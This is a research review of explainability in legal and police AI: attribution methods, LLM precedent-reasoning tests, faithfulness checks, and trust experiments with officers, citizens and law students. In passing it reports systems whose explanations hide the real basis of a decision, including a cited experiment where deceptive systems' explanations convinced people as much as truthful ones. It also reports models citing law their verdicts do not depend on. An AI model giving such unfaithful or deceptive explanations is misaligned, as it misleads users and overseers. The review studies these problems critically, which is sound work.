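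With 50,000 ordinary claims, SHAP gave high scores to distance and type of patient, even though the network correctly decided only 64% of the claims that isolate the sixth condition. A reader of those scores would reasonably have concluded that the network had learned the condition. The network did use both details, but incorrectly. An importance score does not show where a network draws the line between near and far, or whether it treats in-patients and out-patients in opposite ways, as the rule requires. LIME also gave no sign of the error in the cases that Steging and colleagues checked. An explanation can therefore be faithful about what a network uses without revealing that it applies the law wrongly.

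A surrogate model, such as the one researchers have tried with German analysts, could mislead in the opposite way. If it left out distance, it would still agree with a well-trained network on nearly all ordinary claims. It would therefore get a high fidelity score despite omitting a condition that the network applies.

### Attribution scores and real judgments

Nobody knows the complete rule behind a real court's decisions, so researchers compare explanations with the passages that judges or legal experts considered important. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) did this with cases from the European Court of Human Rights in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model built on legal texts, to read the facts of a case and predict one of three outcomes for each article of the Convention: the Court found a violation,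 the applicant claimed one and lost, or nobody claimed one.

The model recognised most violations but only 87 of the 842 failed claims. It usually classified the rest as claims nobody had made. A lawyer would therefore have learned little from the prediction about whether a claim was likely to fail, whatever explanation came with it.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared two attribution methods. Integrated gradients starts from a blank text, moves step by step towards the real one and adds up how much each part changes the output. Contrastive explanations look for the paragraphs that separate the predicted outcome from a chosen alternative, such as a failed claim from a violation. The researchers then checked whether the high-scoring paragraphs were those the judges had referred to in their ruling.

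The correlations were close to zero, between 0.003 and 0.094 in size, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Random scores produced correlations of up to 0.045.

One case concerned a father's contact with his daughter. The Court found that he had received a fair trial, and the model predicted this correctly. The contrastive method ranked first a paragraph about his failure to submit the required documents, which supports the outcome and was mentioned by the judges. But the paragraph it ranked second, about another party's refusal to cooperate, favoured the father. So did the paragraph that integrated gradients ranked first, which described how pleased the girl had been to see him. All three paragraphs are relevant to the dispute, so a hurried reader might accept them as reasons for the prediction without noticing that two of them count against it.

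The correlations may be low because the model relies on something other than legal reasons, because the attribution methods misdescribe the model, or because the judges' references are an incomplete record of what mattered. Staliūnaitė and colleagues favour the first explanation. To test it further, they removed information about legal concepts from the model's internal representation of each case and found no significant effect on its predictions. This result supports their explanation only weakly. The largest fall was 0.26 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, which would be substantial if real, and the two sets of annotated cases were small, at 373 and 735. The model's representation also contained little detectable information about many of the concepts to begin with, so there was little to remove.

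Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite 2023 work by Xu and others in which legal experts often disagreed with each other, as well as with the models, about which passages explained an outcome. No method could match all the experts, and a low score against one expert's highlights might partly reflect that expert's own approach.

The extraction method is less likely to explain the mismatch that Namazov and colleagues found, because their passages scored well on fidelity. The system's reliance on non-legal grounds is a more likely cause. Developers can also make an explanation look acceptable while hiding the real basis of a decision. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found the explanations of deceptive systems as convincing as those of truthful ones.

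### Language models that argue from precedent

Most work since 2025 has dealt with language models, which can write a legal argument instead of highlighting passages. At a minimum, a model should decline when it has nothing to argue from. Early models hardly ever did. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 about US federal cases. The models never declined to say whether a given case was real, although many did decline when asked for a quotation.

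Later tests concern the quality of the argument itself. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, whose team includes Ashley, one of the builders of HYPO, tested models on the type of reasoning that CATO taught to students. They generated pairs of trade-secrets cases, each case with four factors, and gave the models CATO's hierarchy of legal concerns. A formal program worked out the correct answers to three tasks, with 253 test items for each:

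- find every difference that weakens the comparison between the cases
- decide whether a lawyer could emphasise a particular difference, and whether her opponent could play it down
- find all the significant differences, meaning those that a lawyer can emphasise and her opponent cannot play down

The models, all released between May and August 2025, were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Qwen3-235B. All found the differences without error. On the second task, the models that reason step by step scored between 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92% (GPT-5). On the third, they scored between 11% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 34% (Qwen3). The version of Qwen3 that does not reason step by step scored 30% on the second task and 0% on the third.

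The scoring explains some of this sharp drop, because an answer to the third task counted as correct only if the whole list was right. In one published example, the cases had four differences. If Qwen3 judged each one correctly 79% of the time, as it did on the second task, it would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to its actual score. The same calculation gives 72% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 scored lower than Qwen3, so combining the steps must have caused it further difficulty.

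The written reasoning shows how one error arose. In the new case, the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's. gpt-oss-120b classified this as a significant difference from the precedent because it missed a comparable fact there: the earlier defendant had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supports the same legal issue. A lawyer could find the mistake only by checking the hierarchy herself, because the argument reads smoothly without the missing step.

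Longer reasoning isn't a sign of better reasoning either. GPT-5 wrote about 45% more reasoning on average for its wrong answers to the second task than for its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive loops, but harder questions would also lead to more text and more errors. Their conclusion that models have fundamental limitations in this kind of reasoning goes too far, because stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, and the gap between the two versions of Qwen3 shows how much a change in training can improve performance.

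A model may also hold the right information without using it. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* looked for CATO's 26 factors in the internal activity of three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, as they processed short invented passages. A simple classifier could detect every factor almost perfectly from this activity, but so could one that used only the words and word pairs in the text. The signals may therefore reflect typical wording rather than legal meaning. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same internal feature was the best single sign both that someone could reverse-engineer a product and that the defendant had done so, which courts treat as different facts. The experiment did not test whether the models' answers depend on any of these signals, which would require suppressing or amplifying a signal and seeing whether the answer changes.

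### Giving the model a procedure, or a formal partner

Prescribing the steps is one way to make a model's argument reflect its decision. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues tried this in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025), using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on invented credit card applications. The procedure starts from a default outcome, such as rejection. A precedent can defeat the default if it had the opposite outcome and the new case contains all its factors. A more detailed precedent can then defeat that one, and so on. Unlike the theory of precedential constraint, the procedure does not depend on which side a factor favours.

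Suppose the bank once rejected an applicant with a limited credit history, and approved another who had a limited credit history and a low income but a long and stable job. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The second precedent is irrelevant because the new applicant has neither the low income nor the long and stable job. Nothing defeats the rejection, so the procedure rejects the application.

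Fungwacharakorn and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, the model received all the cases and predicted the outcome. In the second, it also received instructions to follow the procedure. In the third, it only decided which precedents were relevant and which factors they contained, and a formal solver did the rest. The figures show how often GPT-4o agreed with the correct result of the procedure when the default was rejection. Each row covers 50 new cases.

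| Factors in the new case | Model alone | Model told to follow the procedure | Model with formal solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% | 64% | 24% |
| 8 | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| 10 | 18% | 28% | 98% |

The instructions helped a little here, but when approval was the default, they made GPT-4o less accurate on cases of every size. The models sometimes departed from the procedure by counting the factors for and against the applicant, despite instructions not to consider which side a factor favoured. Even a clear account of a prescribed method therefore does not prove that the model followed it.

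The solver's results on complicated cases are weaker evidence for formal reasoning than Fungwacharakorn and colleagues suggest, because there were only ten possible factors. A new case with all ten makes every precedent relevant, so a model could hardly go wrong by calling them relevant. When the new case has six factors, only about one precedent in 16 is relevant, and the models accepted far too many. The solver then reasoned correctly from the wrong precedents, much as the police intake tool can reason correctly from a misread fact.

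Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues, in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text* (2025), let a program learn the rules as well. They used a language model, Mistral Small, to turn the artificial tort and benefit cases into prose. Versions of LEGAL-BERT then extracted the facts, and a second program learned rules with exceptions from 1,000 cases. In a small criminal example of how this second program works, witnesses have testified against both Mary and John, and the program has to learn that Mary is innocent and John is not. It first learns that a person is guilty if a witness testifies against them. Under this rule Mary would wrongly be guilty. The witness against her is a liar, so the program adds an exception for witnesses who are liars.

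The complete system performed about as well as leading classifiers on the artificial cases. Unlike SHAP, it lets a lawyer compare the learned rules with the statute and notice a missing distance condition or a wrong limit. But the program may learn a rule that fits its examples by accident, as a rule of guilt based on two defendants shows. The prose was also easier to process than a real case file because a model had written it from the facts that LEGAL-BERT had to find.

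### Whether the verdict depends on the law it cites

Most people will use a language model without a formal solver attached, and its answer will usually cite a statute or precedent. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the model's verdict depends on the authority it cites. They used seven open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, Gemma 3, two sizes of Qwen3, and their own reconstruction of Legal-Δ, a model trained for legal reasoning.

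Sadhu and colleagues kept the facts of each case the same, changed the legal authority and recorded whether the model's verdict changed. For example, if prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters, a model should probably find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not of Article 3, which prohibits torture. Each model received 30 cases per task.

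| Task | What changed | Cases in which the verdict changed, from lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Article 8 became Article 3 | 31% to 59% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | The area of law in question | 30% to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The obligation in question | 43% to 50% |
| Choosing the holding of a US case | The name of the cited precedent | 0% to 22% |

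The right authority appeared in 67% to 100% of the models' answers, but their verdicts changed far less often. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a correct citation is poor evidence that the verdict depends on the cited authority.

The conclusion seems right, but these percentages do not measure how often the reasoning was false. Sometimes the same verdict is correct under both articles. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict in only 33% of the human rights cases, yet it was the most accurate model on that task, at 89%. The result for precedent names is even less worrying, since the rest of the text may be enough for a careful lawyer to identify the holding after the researchers changed the case's name to *Doe v. Roe*.

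Pairs of questions with different correct answers give better evidence. The confidentiality agreements included 12 such pairs for each model, and the verdict changed in only 50% to 67% of them. In the other four to six, the model gave the same answer to both questions, so at least one answer was wrong. These errors may still be ordinary legal mistakes, because a model can take a clause into account but apply it wrongly. Either way, a reader who accepted the wrong answer because it cited the right clause would have been misled.

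The human rights verdicts were also unstable. Between 14% and 23% of them changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. A defendant might reasonably object to a verdict that depends on phrasing, even if the accompanying text is well argued.

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to infer which way each model was leaning from its internal activity after every sentence. On the human rights cases, the models always named the article before their decision had settled. This order is weak evidence that the article guided the decision, because the prompt required the models to name the article and they did so in their opening sentence. After the decision had settled, the six models with results on this measure mentioned the article again in only 20% to 70% of cases. This is also weak evidence that they weren't using the article, because a model can use an article without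 repeating its name.

Model size had no consistent effect. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was in the middle of the range on the human rights cases and had the highest figure on the Supreme Court opinions. The study does not cover the strongest models of 2026, but Sadhu and colleagues cite other recent work with similar results. Somov and others altered the intermediate reasoning steps in twelve models and found that the final answers often stayed the same. Jambula changed the facts of US tort cases and checked whether a model's account of which factors mattered changed too. It changed for moderately typical factors but not for the most typical ones, perhaps because the model was repeating what textbooks say about such cases.

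A defence lawyer with access to the model could run this check on her client's case. She would change the fact the explanation relies on, run the case several times with different wording and see whether the verdict changes. If it never does, the stated reason was not necessary for the verdict, but it may still have been sufficient, like the short wait of the bicycle buyer whose delivery had also failed. She would therefore have to remove the other possible reasons too before she could argue that the explanation was false.

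## Controlled experiments with police officers and people who report crimes

Computer tests involve no readers, so Dutch researchers have also run controlled experiments with serving police officers, retired officers and members of the public. Participants were randomly assigned to receive advice with or without an explanation. Explanations made no clear difference to the serving officers' trust, but considerably raised the trust of people reporting online fraud. Neither result shows that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad, because the researchers did not vary whether the advice was right in either case.

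### Escape routes and professional intuition

For *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) sent an online survey to about 400 officers through four local police departments in spring 2021. The survey presented a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and 124 officers completed at least one of these scenarios. In each, the offenders had just fled, and the officer had to help seal off the area by choosing one of two locations on a map. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of the locations.

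The researchers had interviewed police officers beforehand to learn which location experience would suggest. The officers said that cash-machine robbers almost always get away by highway in fast cars, so one location was near the highway entrance and the other was not. The experiment randomly varied whether the system recommended the location that fitted this intuition or the one that contradicted it, and whether it gave a one-sentence reason. The reason for the location near the highway was that robbers often flee that way. The reason for the other was that choosing it would stop the suspects escaping into the neighbouring town.

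Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. They completed 294 scenarios between them.

| Average trust (number of scenarios) | No reason | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice fits intuition | 5.26 (56) | 5.25 (76) |
| Advice contradicts intuition | 4.73 (72) | 4.98 (90) |

Participants trusted advice an estimated 0.38 points more when it matched their intuition, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). Trust was an estimated 0.13 points higher when the advice came with a reason, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

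Officers trusted contrary advice somewhat less than advice that confirmed their intuition, but even contrary advice without a reason scored 4.73, above the midpoint of 4. Selten and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Trust was also fairly weakly connected with what officers did. By the paper's simplest calculation, an officer with the average trust of the least trusting group had a 56% chance of following the recommendation, compared with 59% for an officer with the average trust of the most trusting group. The fit with intuition may have affected choices more than this difference suggests, since an officer can rate a recommendation favourably out of politeness and still drive to the other location.

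The null result for explanations needs similar caution. With a sample of this size, the true effect of giving a reason could be anything from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 0.40, slightly more than the estimated effect of fitting the officer's intuition. Separate figures for advice that fits intuition and advice that contradicts it are also more useful than the overall average, because an officer who already agrees with the advice hardly needs a reason. A reason made no difference to trust in advice that fit. For contrary advice, trust was 0.25 points higher with a reason, which closed about half the gap between the two kinds of advice.

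That may be noise. Selten and colleagues had registered a plan to test whether reasons work differently for advice that fits an officer's own view and advice that contradicts it, but dropped it as a formal hypothesis because they found little support for it in earlier research. They ran the test anyway and found no significant difference. The plausible range for the extra benefit of a reason when advice is contrary ran from -0.37 to 0.89 points. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether explanations help when an officer disagrees with the tool, which is what a police force considering adding them would most want to know.

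The groups also differed slightly in their general trust in technology. Officers who received fitting advice without a reason scored 5.60 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.03 to 5.16 in the other groups. This could have raised their trust in the advice and hidden a small benefit from reasons. Selten and colleagues consider the difference too small to matter and suggest that the fitting advice may have caused it.

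A bigger problem is that the reasons were weak. In the burglary scenario, two offenders flee on a scooter with a German licence plate. Intuition suggests that they took the fastest road to Germany, and the reason for choosing the other location is that burglars often flee by quiet roads. Any officer already knows that, and it has no bearing on where this scooter went. A sighting of the scooter on a back road would have been a much better reason. The experiment therefore shows that a one-line generality does little to overturn professional intuition, but it doesn't test the paper's broader conclusion that even well-explained recommendations fail to do so.

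Selten and colleagues interpret the officers' preference for advice that matched their expectations as confirmation bias, but it might also have been good judgement. If nine in ten cash-machine robbers take the highway, advice to look elsewhere is probably wrong, and an officer should trust it less. The preference is a bias only if officers give contrary advice less weight than it deserves. The experiment measured trust and compliance. It could not measure accuracy or show how much weight the advice deserved, because the offenders were invented and neither location was correct.

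Some officers in the survey chose a location without seeing any recommendation. The researchers left this group out of the analysis because they could not use it to test their hypotheses. Comparing it with the other groups would have shown how often officers pick the intuitive location unaided, and therefore how much the recommendations changed their choices.

### Patrol areas with right and wrong answers

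Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, did include both right and wrong advice. Besides the twelve retired officers mentioned earlier, they tested 180 lay people recruited online. In each of eight rounds, participants saw a map with several possible areas to patrol and read investigation notes, such as a diary entry about offenders escaping through alleys. They chose an area, saw which one the AI assistant recommended, and then made a final choice. Each round had a three-minute limit. A correct choice earned ten points, a wrong one lost ten, and the top three scorers would receive a bonus.

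A quarter of the participants saw only the recommendation. The others also saw an explanation in text, pictures or both. The explanations included a confidence percentage, the share each main factor contributed, a similar case from police records and the weather forecast.

Officers reported higher trust with text and pictures together, but this result is based on about three people. One of the officers who saw no explanation had rated such systems 2 out of 10 for trust before the experiment, and wrote that using AI for predictive policing is "fundamentally wrong". In groups this small, one sceptic could account for part of the difference. Among the lay people, with 45 in each group, the format had no detectable effect on trust.

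As with the officers, no explanation format improved the lay people's appropriate reliance. However, they rated pictures, with or without text, as more useful than no explanation. The paper reports that format accounted for 20% of the variation in these ratings, but its test statistic implies less than 1%.

The researchers themselves assigned which advice was right, along with the amount of police experience behind the notes and the amount of data behind the AI's recommendation. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that explanations don't help people judge advice.

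| Round | Experience behind the notes | Data behind the AI | Notes right? | AI right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Low | High | No | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Low | No | Yes |
| 4 | High | High | Yes | No |
| 5 | High | Low | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Low | High | No | No |
| 7 | Low | Low | Yes | No |
| 8 | High | Low | Yes | No |

The notes were right in all four rounds in which they came from long experience and in only one of the other four, so it was useful to consider who had written them. The AI was right in two of the four rounds in which it had plenty of data and in two of the four in which it had little, so considering how well informed it was gave participants no help in deciding whether to follow it.

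Explanations can help people separate good advice from bad only if they differ between the two. Mehrotra and colleagues describe nothing in their explanations that would have helped people identify the wrong recommendations. Their result suggests that people may trust an explanation that contains no useful signal, but it is weak evidence about a real tool whose confidence scores rise when it is more likely to be right.

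The participants scored poorly. The officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds and the lay people in about three. Anyone who copied the AI every time would have got four right, and anyone who always followed the notes would have got five.

The study also used several measures of appropriate trust, which can conflict. Under one measure, participants should rely on whichever source is better informed. In round 6 that was the AI, so following it counted as appropriate trust even though the AI was wrong, but was a mistake under the usual measure of appropriate reliance.

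The written comments may be more instructive than the scores. Half the officers wrote that they had worked out their own answer before looking at the AI's. Twelve of the lay people reported that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work. One of them had read that the army controlled the region around Assen, could not see what a police officer should make of this, and accepted the AI's answer. But one of the retired officers found the information about a military unit useful because it meant that the police would need to plan a joint operation.

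Only 12 of the 180 people (7%) mentioned this, but they did so unprompted in open comments, and others may have stopped checking the advice without mentioning it. The explanation was supposed to make the advice easier to check, but it contained so much unfamiliar material that these 12 stopped checking.

The expert officers were between 65 and 70 years old. Most had held senior positions, and only two had heard of or used AI in predictive policing. The researchers recruited retired officers partly because serving officers were hesitant to take part while the EU's AI Act was under discussion. Officers who still patrol would know the streets better and might also be more used to taking instructions from a screen.

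### People whom the tool advises not to report

The Dutch fraud intake tool may advise people not to report a purchase that went wrong. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, built a mock version to test how the public reacts to different explanations. In their first experiment, 717 participants used it to report online fraud, and all received the same recommendation. The recommendation came with an account of how the system works (a procedural explanation), the reason for this recommendation (a rationale), both or neither. The participants then decided whether to file a report.

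*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) concludes that any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 participants, added specific instructions for getting the outcome the person wanted. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues describe the effect of these instructions on trust as limited but real.

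An earlier news item from ALGOPOL, the project behind the research, gives more weight to the explanation's content. The item, *Increasing trust in the police*, reports that a rationale had a substantial effect in the team's first study, while a procedural explanation had only a small one.

A procedural explanation is the same for everyone, so it cannot help a buyer work out whether the tool is wrong about her. If it increases trust almost as much as a rationale does, people's trust has little to do with whether they can judge the advice. The article suggests that people may indeed be responding to seeing the government make an effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. But if a procedural explanation barely increases trust, people are responding to the reasons a rationale gives. Adding a group that received a few courteous sentences with no information could have helped to decide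 between these interpretations.

Other experiments with the public also suggest that trust can come from things unrelated to reasons. In *When trust turns digital*, Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2025) had 638 people in the UK report a hypothetical crime online, and varied features such as the follow-up message from the police. They argue that such relational cues matter in online reporting. In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2023) found that people who learned of a successful use of an algorithm trusted the decision more, which in turn increased their support for police use of algorithms.

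After the fraud experiment, the police asked Nieuwenhuizen to apply its findings, and she rewrote every message in which the tool advises against reporting to include a reason. Before this change, according to ALGOPOL, 72% of people who received this advice filed a report anyway. In the experiment, only 9.4% of those who saw a reason did so.

ALGOPOL presents this as a reduction that a rationale can achieve, but the two figures come from very different people. The 72% figure comes from users of the real tool, many of whom had presumably lost money and wanted it back. The survey participants had lost nothing and could drop the matter without consequence, so many would probably have dropped it without any explanation. The fair comparison is with the participants who saw the same recommendation without an explanation.

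Even a large, real increase in compliance would be good only if the advice was right. Suppose the tool advises 1,000 people not to report, and 100 of them are victims of fraud (both numbers are invented). If 72% ignore the advice, the police receive 648 unnecessary reports and 72 from victims. If only 9.4% ignore it, and victims find the explanation as convincing as everyone else does, the police receive about 85 unnecessary reports and about nine from victims. The police have much less work, but about 63 more victims never file a report.

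Whether the victims would be equally convinced depends on the reason they see. ALGOPOL gives two examples from the rewritten messages, that the person has not waited long enough and that the police system lists the web shop as trustworthy. A buyer who has waited three weeks can see that the first reason is wrong and file her report. A buyer cheated by a listed shop has no such way to check the second, and may well conclude that she was mistaken. The two reasons might increase average trust by the same amount, although only the first lets the reader catch an error. An experiment in which everyone receives the same recommendation cannot show this difference.

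Explanations might still improve advice in a way that tests of readers would not detect. Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, summarised in Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, found that public organisations often improve their algorithms when they have to provide insight into them. This could plausibly happen with the fraud tool, because someone who has to write down why a certain kind of report is not fraud may find no good reason for classifying it that way.

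### Why the public responded and the officers did not

The obvious explanation is that officers, unlike the public, have professional judgement to fall back on. A person who has never read the criminal code cannot easily tell whether failing to deliver a bicycle counts as fraud, so she relies on the tool's answer. An officer already has an opinion about escape routes before the system produces its output.

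This can be only part of the answer, because the lay people in the patrol study had no experience either, and explanations did not increase their trust. But the two groups of lay people received very different material. A buyer who learns from the tool that she must wait five days knows what to do next. The lay people choosing patrol areas got a page of percentages and local details but no way to weigh them, and the officers in the survey got a general statement about burglars. Perhaps people respond to a reason when it is new to them and they can see how it is relevant to their decision, but nobody has tested this directly in policing.

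The decisions also differed. A public body that turns a person away without giving a reason seems high-handed, so an explanation could improve matters considerably. The officers received a suggestion they could ignore without consequence, and their trust was already fairly high.

Sample size may also explain some of the contrast. The fraud experiments had 1,722 participants and could detect effects that a survey of 124 officers would miss. The range of plausible effects on officers extends to 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, so it would be premature to tell a police force that giving reasons influences the public but not its staff.

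None of the three teams told participants how often the system had been right before. An officer deciding whether to leave the highway for a back road would surely want to know this, and the result from Hobson and colleagues suggests that a system's success might persuade people even when its reasons do not. But their participants were members of the public, so this too would need testing on officers.

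### Whether officers' resistance helps

According to Selten and colleagues, officers who weigh a system's advice against their own judgement can catch faulty recommendations but may also reject sound ones. They may, for example, reject advice from a system that its developers have carefully corrected for bias, because such advice will often contradict established habits.

Which of these matters more depends on whether the officer or the system is usually right when they disagree. Suppose they choose different locations in 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. Suppose also that the officer cannot tell good advice from bad, and so is equally likely to overrule either. The table gives the number of correct decisions.

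| | System right in 70 of 100 | System right in 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer overrules it 60% of the time | 46 | 54 |
| Officer overrules it 20% of the time | 62 | 38 |

Whether officers do better by sticking to their own judgement depends on how accurate the system is. The Dutch survey cannot show whether doing so helped, because it contained no correct locations. The patrol study did include correct locations, but its design favoured participants who stuck to the notes. Exactly one of the two sources was right in five of the eight rounds, and in three of those five it was the notes.

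Appropriate reliance, which means rejecting wrong recommendations more often than right ones, would help. In the example with the good system, an officer who rejected 20% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones would make 74 correct decisions, more than either officer in the table. An explanation is useful to the extent that it widens the gap between those two rates, and none of these experiments found that explanations widened it.

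Officers' resistance to advice they disagree with does not correct errors they share with the system. If the police have mostly patrolled one district, their records will show most crime there, and officers will remember most crime there too. A system trained on those records will recommend the district, and the officers will find the advice sensible. In the survey, officers gave their highest ratings to advice that agreed with their experience, and adding an explanation made no difference to those ratings. Selten and colleagues conclude that a police force cannot rely on individual officers to judge the quality of its systems and needs organisational safeguards as well.

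Officers may also become less resistant to the system's advice over time. Each officer in the survey saw at most three recommendations from an unfamiliar system, and Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems. An officer who has seen the system get fifty escape routes right might stop comparing its advice with her own judgement, and would then be less likely to notice an error. Real pursuits are also faster than an online survey, and officers often handle them in small teams, so a colleague's opinion may influence them more than the sentence on the screen.

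## Controlled experiments on legal decisions

Researchers have also tested AI advice on people who decide legal questions, from online volunteers judging guilt to serving judges setting bail. Most compared people with and without AI help, which measures the effect of the help as a whole but not what the explanation adds. The few who varied the explanation mostly tested highlighted text.

### Highlighted text

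In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) studied disputes over internet domain names, in which a panel decides whether to transfer a name to a trademark owner. One of their systems predicts the decision and highlights the passages to which the network gave most weight. In a test with 61 people, the highlighting did not demonstrably make decisions faster or more accurate, though a test of that size could easily miss a small benefit. Readers also had to work out for themselves which side each passage favoured, as in the case about a father's contact with his daughter.

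A larger experiment found that highlighting saves time. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 US law students three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and asked questions about each. A commercial AI tool had summarised each complaint in one sentence and highlighted the complaint's words according to how much they influenced the summary. Students saw the summary, the highlighting, both or neither.

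Students given only the shading finished in just under 16 minutes on average, compared with just over 22 for those without AI. Accuracy hardly differed, ranging from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups. Nielsen and colleagues call the highest and lowest groups statistically equivalent, but their test rules out only differences of more than about seven percentage points.

The shading was meant to explain the summary, but the fastest students saw only the shading, so they must have used it as a guide to the document. Students who saw both saved less time, and the summary alone made no difference. The result therefore supports shading as a reading aid, but it is weak evidence that explaining an AI output helps people judge it.

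The experiment also could not show whether the shading helps people catch errors, because the researchers used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated fit to publish. Of the 100 available complaints, 58 met that standard, and the other 42 would have made a more demanding test.

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) analysed the same experiment separately in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* to check whether shading drew students towards some parts of a complaint at the expense of others. They compared students who had the summary with students who also had the shading, and found no difference in how long each part of the text was on screen. This is mildly reassuring, but a shaded sentence and its unshaded neighbours are usually on screen together, so screen time cannot show which of them a student read.

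### Recommendations with quotations

Newer tools can quote the evidence for each recommendation. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, built one for Californian debt cases in which the defendant never responded. In these cases, a court may rule for the company claiming the debt only if its papers meet about a dozen requirements, such as proof of who has owned the debt. Court staff have a few minutes to check each case. The researchers audited 100 cases in which a court had granted judgment and found four with defects that should have prevented any judgment and 37 with errors that the company should have had to correct first.

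The tool first uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to pick out quotations and tables relevant to a requirement. A program then searches the original file for each one and discards any it cannot find. Finally, the model receives the remaining passages and writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites them. This order is better for fidelity than asking a model to justify an answer it has already given, because the final step has only the quoted passages to work from.

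Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Those with the tool were 5.6% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were greatest for requirements that involve a long search through the file, where the tool cut errors by up to 53%.

Some of this gain in accuracy may come from speed. When a student ran out of time, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. Students without the tool were slower, so they may have been recorded as accepting defects they never reached. Court staff under pressure may make the same kind of error, so the tool could still help them, but little of that benefit would come from better judgement.

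The experiment also had no group that saw the recommendations without the quotations. Worledge and colleagues included quotations because earlier research suggests that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, while LIME and SHAP scores can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. This reasoning is plausible, but a comparison with unaided students cannot show whether the quotations themselves helped. Quotations also don't show reviewers what the tool missed. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a quoted payment date is in the file, but if the tool missed a second document with a different date, the recommendation can still be wrong even though every quotation is genuine.

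Other recent trials with language models have the same limitation. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes one with 127 students at two US law schools. It tested a tool that bases its analysis on legal sources and a model that reasons at length before answering. Such tools differ in much more than their citations, so a difference in results would not show the effect of the citations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examines explanations and sources directly, but in its first study only one of the three questions each person answered was about health or law, and the example given, whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado, is something people can look up.

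### When confidence is the only measure

*Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (2022) reports a survey of 138 people with legal backgrounds. Participants saw a predicted decision in a lease dispute and rated their confidence in it before and after seeing a SHAP explanation. Some groups hardly changed their ratings, but the judges became markedly more confident.

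This is one of the few results on explanations that come from judges, but it supports few conclusions. The survey measured confidence in the prediction rather than whether the prediction was right. Everyone saw the explanation, so the judges might have become more confident just from thinking about the case for longer. The increase also appeared in only one of several professional groups, which makes a chance result more likely.

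The judges' confidence may also have been misplaced, since Lakkaraju and Bastani found in *How do I fool you?* (2019) that misleading explanations can lead people with legal training to trust a biased bail model.

Ratings can also fail to detect real differences. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023), lay people overwhelmingly rated forensic evidence from an algorithm as reliable, credible and scientific, whichever version they saw. If nearly everyone chooses the top of the scale, a better explanation can't score higher, and a worse one may not score lower.

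### Advice before or after a first opinion

When people see an AI's advice may matter more than how its explanation is worded, because those who have already formed an opinion can compare it with the advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* with lay people who judged whether defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as "high" or "low" without giving reasons.

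In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. One group gave its own judgement (high, medium or low probability of guilt), then saw the advice and confirmed or changed it. The other group saw the advice first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave its own judgement. The advice matched the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. These are the results for the third case.

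| | Own judgement first (74 people) | Wrong advice first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct | 49 (66%) | 28 (37%) |
| Response to the advice: correct | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| Response to the advice: accepted it | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |
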